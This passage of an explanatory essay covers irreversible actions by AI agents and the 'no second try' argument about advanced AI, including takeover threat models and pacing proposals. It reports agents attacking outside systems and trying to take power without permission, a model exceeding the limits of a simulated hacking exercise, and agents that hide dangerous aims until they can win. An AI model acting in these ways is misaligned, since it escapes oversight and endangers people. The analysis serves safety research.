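| Irreversible | Nothing can undo the action or make up for it, as when a secret leaks | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 percent are classed as irreversible and 15 percent as fully restorable. By default, an agent must ask before using a tool from the last three classes, and any tool not on the list counts as irreversible.

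The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, and agreed with 75. Sufi judged 67 harder to undo than the draft label implied, and 6 easier. The review suggests that even people who study reversibility closely can find it hard to classify, although it was not an independent check.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their system would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could identify the action that carried out an attacker's instructions. The system would have asked before all 29, whereas a simpler rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have asked before 18. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, only nine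 more than the simpler rule. A replay cannot show whether a person would have refused permission.

Undoing an action can also do harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, and left the file unchanged if both edits had changed the same line. In another test, a standard command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

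These problems get worse as other people build on the mistake. A user can restore a file in seconds, but if a country has spent ten years adapting its factories to a flawed power grid, restoring the old grid could do more damage than keeping the flawed one.

Blocking actions that seem hard to undo has drawbacks too, because it can make agents worse at their tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. The system scores each step of the undo plan from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if any step scores below 0.8. They tested six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse. On retail tasks, the score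 of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure only task completion, so they do not show how much harm the system prevented.

If an action cannot be undone, a classifier can only make the agent stop or ask. That is valuable when a person knows the answer, but labeling an unprecedented action correctly does not make it safer.

### Rehearsing in a simulator

A simulator lets an agent practise even irreversible actions and start again after each failure, but what the agent learns about safety is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose that, at every step, the simulator's probability for any outcome is off by at most 1 in a million. The chance that a 1,000-step plan ends in disaster then differs between the simulator and the real world by at most 1 in 1,000. If the plan runs 10,000 times in the simulator without a disaster, its simulated risk is probably below 3 in 10,000, so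 its real risk is probably below 1.3 in 1,000.

It is hard to know how accurate a simulator is. Engineers can compare a driving simulator with millions of real journeys, but they cannot check how it treats an event that has never happened. Kosoy mentions surgery and controlling a spacecraft as tasks for which training in a simulator may be unreliable, because the simulator leaves out details of the physical world.

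Rehearsing more in a simulator does not reveal what the simulator omits. If a computer model of the Castle Bravo bomb had left out the reaction in lithium-7, it would have underestimated the yield every time, no matter how many teams ran it.

Small experiments can reveal some omissions. Physicists could have fired fast neutrons at a little lithium-7 in a laboratory and measured the tritium produced. But they would first have had to suspect that the reaction mattered, and they instead learned of it from the explosion.

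## The argument that AI allows no second try

The scientists who misjudged the Castle Bravo bomb survived to study their mistake. Some AI researchers doubt that humanity will get the same chance if it misjudges a very advanced AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some future AI systems will be able to cause a civilisation-scale error.
2. Safe behaviour in weaker systems does not ensure safe behaviour in those.
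3. Earlier, smaller failures will not teach people enough.
4. No outside party could repair the damage.

If all four are true, the first serious failure may also be the last.

### Space probes and the Maginot Line

The argument's best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its aims. In the second it could do both, so people survive only if it never tries to kill them. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

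Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares AI with other projects that nobody could repeat after a failure. In 1982 engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. They had made the lander's software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but this update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections.

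NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours leaked through a valve and built up during 11 months in zero gravity. NASA understood the physics well, but no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months.

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and learn from it. But when the German army came through the Ardennes in 1940, France fell before it could use what it had learned. A project can therefore include many recoverable errors and still allow only one try overall.

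A single try does not make failure likely, though. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that both sides in a war get one try, and Germany's invasion of France succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). If the water is poisoned, the drinker will never learn from the mistake, but the water almost certainly isn't poisoned. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, because they had practised on tasks that were similar enough and less dangerous.

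Carlsmith separates the claim that people get only one try from the claim that they cannot learn enough beforehand. The argument depends mainly on the second. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that none of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Could an AI do that much damage?

*The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, supports the first premise by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Systems as versatile as people would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability, including science and warfare.

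Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about AI but worries about serious damage sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall short of a civilisation-scale error, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

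The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise production. Hospitals and banks also have to change their procedures and satisfy regulators before they can rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require a system to work reliably in minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. This would keep most errors local and give institutions time to respond.

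This is a good reason to doubt that a clever system will soon control a power grid just because it could run one. It is less reassuring about an AI taking power without permission, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. AI companies can also adopt their models much faster than hospitals can, and already use them to help build the next ones.

Yudkowsky would also question whether a good record on minor tasks is enough. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because a thief has a reason to repay the loan and wait.

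### How much can weaker systems teach?

Critics of the second and third premises expect capabilities to grow gradually, so that developers make many attempts at controlling general AI systems before any could overpower humanity. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch and study them.

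Yudkowsky agrees that such experiments are useful but doubts that they will teach enough. A system that could defeat humanity has a real opportunity to do so, which a weak system lacks, and no safe experiment can remove this difference. How much it matters depends on how a badly trained agent behaves before it gets that opportunity.

For example, suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that training has given an agent dangerous aims. If such an agent would misbehave in 1 percent of tests, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour reduce that chance to about 1 in 93,000. But if such an agent would behave well until it was strong enough to win, it would pass every test, and the chance would still be 1 in 5.

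Marks argues that the first patient agents may be clumsy. Developers might notice one making plans to wait, and could then look for similar signs in its successors. But correcting an agent's behaviour may remove its clumsy attempts without changing its aims, and the next agent may hide those aims better.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy in which developers set up several safeguards to detect a misaligned model and then correct it, so they don't have to get everything right at first. The safeguards are like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This is a sensible way to use early failures, but the safeguards must keep working as the models improve, and an error could disable them, just as one disabled the Viking engineers' means of correcting errors.

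Some pessimists doubt that people will use such opportunities well. In a discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one participant wrote that optimists often ask whether people could solve the problem, while pessimists ask whether they will. People have a poor record of getting even easy projects right on the first few tries.

Learning also has to continue after the first success, because developers may go on to build more powerful systems. If every generation of models carried a 1 percent risk of ending humanity, humanity would probably not survive 100 generations. If developers learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, the chance of surviving all 100 would be about 98 percent.

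The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak AI systems will apply to stronger ones, so neither can settle the dispute by showing that people can learn something from weak systems. The evidence from current agents trained to be cautious is mixed and does not yet provide a reliable estimate of how much will apply.

### The analogy with human evolution

People who expect lessons from weak AI systems to stop applying often cite human evolution. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years, then very quickly once people began to accumulate culture. People also came to want things that do nothing to spread their genes, such as contraception. By analogy, AI might suddenly become much more capable, and whatever had kept it safe might stop working.

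The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this leap had a cause that is absent from AI development. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species' genes only slightly. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

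AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, not billions of short-lived ones whose learning is then discarded. Pope concludes that AI could not make a comparable sudden gain by keeping learning that is now lost.

This objection greatly weakens evolution as evidence for a sudden leap, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require a sudden leap. The Mars Observer's fuel leaked gradually, and the German army crossed the border one unit after another. Gradual change helps only if people can understand what is going wrong and correct it in time.

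Pope also accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems contributed to AI research. He expects this speedup to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks that researchers can study it in advance and that most safety methods would keep working. Because this prediction is about AI itself, experiments can test it better than comparisons with early humans can.

### Could anyone repair the damage?

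The fourth premise seems obvious if an AI has killed everyone, but others might stop it before then. Carlsmith examines this possibility using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage if it would succeed in an attempt to kill or disempower all of humanity. The first time any AI has such an advantage is a "first critical try", because people's survival then depends on what the AI chooses to do.

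Carlsmith points out that many AI systems might together have an advantage that none of them has alone, and distinguishes four cases.

| Who could overpower humanity | Can people prevent this situation? |
|---|---|
| One agent acting alone | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Several agents working together | This is harder, because people may need AI agents to restrain other AI agents |
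| Many agents seeking power separately within a short time | This is harder still, because preventing communication between the agents is not enough |
| Many agents seeking power separately over a long time | This is easier than the short-term case, because people have longer to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world. If they succeed, one agent's failure need not be final, because other people and systems can contain it. This would restore some of the protection the hundred foragers had when the poison harmed only the taster.

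The protection depends on the others not failing too. AI systems with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and they could seek power at the same time without planning to cooperate. A war might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's rebellion might encourage others to join.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to cooperate with one another, because they could gain more by dividing the world's resources among themselves than by enforcing human laws. No such systems exist to test this prediction, and Carlsmith thinks people could limit their opportunities to coordinate, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people. But Yudkowsky is right that relying on several AI systems to restrain one another does not by itself create a second try, because nobody will be able to replace the arrangement if it fails completely.

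### Ignorance and misaligned aims

Another reply is that a capable agent may not need to learn about every danger by trial and error, because it might foresee many more disasters than people can.

Foresight helps when an agent would otherwise err through ignorance, but not when the agent understands what will happen and acts anyway. Knowing more about mushrooms can help a cook avoid mistaking a death cap for an edible one, but it makes a poisoner more dangerous.

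Suppose an AI agent designs a crop to feed more people, and the crop spreads and destroys other plants. The agent wanted a good result but did not know enough to foresee the harm. Now suppose a second agent deliberately disables a country's power stations so that nobody can switch it off. This agent would have achieved what it wanted, even though people would call the result a catastrophe. Researchers call the second agent misaligned because its aims conflict with what people want.

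Methods for safe exploration address only the first failure. An agent that asks a mentor about unfamiliar situations might have shown its crop to an ecologist. An agent that intends to disable the power stations has no reason to ask, and rehearsing in a simulator would make its plan more likely to work. To prevent the second failure, developers have to give agents different aims, detect bad aims or keep agents from acting on them.

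Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that misalignment allows only one try if it produces an agent that schemes to seize power. In this reader's view, an agent that merely games its tests or behaves erratically would not threaten humanity's survival. The distinction is useful because developers can more easily observe and correct an agent that does not hide its faults. But an agent could make an irreversible error without seeking power. The chemists who introduced CFCs did not intend to damage the ozone layer, and a well-meaning agent could make a similar mistake with something that spreads faster.

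Agents can also fail without being ignorant or hostile. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests are an example. More knowledge would not have prevented them, because the model had already considered what the exercise allowed. The attacks did not require an aim of causing disaster either, since the model could have given too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the limits.

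### Slowing development to learn from smaller errors

One commenter restated Yudkowsky's argument as a problem of control, in which a system goes off course faster than people can correct it. On this view, people could make AI safer by correcting errors faster or by slowing development, which Amodei calls "pacing".

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

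*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit the pace of development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

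His main proposal for limiting self-improvement is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Waiting gives people time to discover a model's faults before the model influences its successors. Suppose a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of use and takes 30 days to appear on average. Researchers would have a 37 percent chance of seeing it within 14 days, 86 percent within 60 days and 95 percent within 90. But waiting would not reveal a fault that the model could hide, unless researchers used the time to find better ways to detect it.

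Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tying capability limits to what developers have learned. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would agree not to exceed a given level of capability until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, this limit would remain until researchers had made the necessary progress.

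The companies would still need to measure capability. Pachocki proposed combining pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with other measurements. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone could miss dangerous new abilities.

### How quickly the time may shrink

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not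 be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

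The forum page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's may have doubled a year later for the same reason. That would be one improvement reaching two companies at different times, not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

OpenAI's data suggest an even sharper change, with its models' loss falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. Broader measures of capability show no matching jump. To explain the gap, METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use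 additional output (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

People may also recognise a warning late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

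### Is the proposed delay long enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If people would lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay this by only 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

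The longer wait that Amodei recommends would make a much larger difference. Suppose six generations would have taken three years at the earlier pace but take 18 months at twice that pace. If companies made no progress while waiting, a 14-day wait per generation would restore less than three of the lost 18 months, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would restore about 12 to 18. In practice the waits would restore less, because people and older models would keep doing research.

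In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful management and moderate caution are enough to make advanced AI safe. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, developing it more slowly may only postpone the failure. Amodei replies that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But its managers would have to recognise this in time, despite commercial pressure to continue.

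Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Amodei compares outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf's summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this by calling for binding laws.

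National laws would still leave out developers in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several leading laboratories in several countries. If one company waits 90 days while a rival immediately uses its new model to build the next, the first company learns more about its own model, but the rival may still make an irreversible error.
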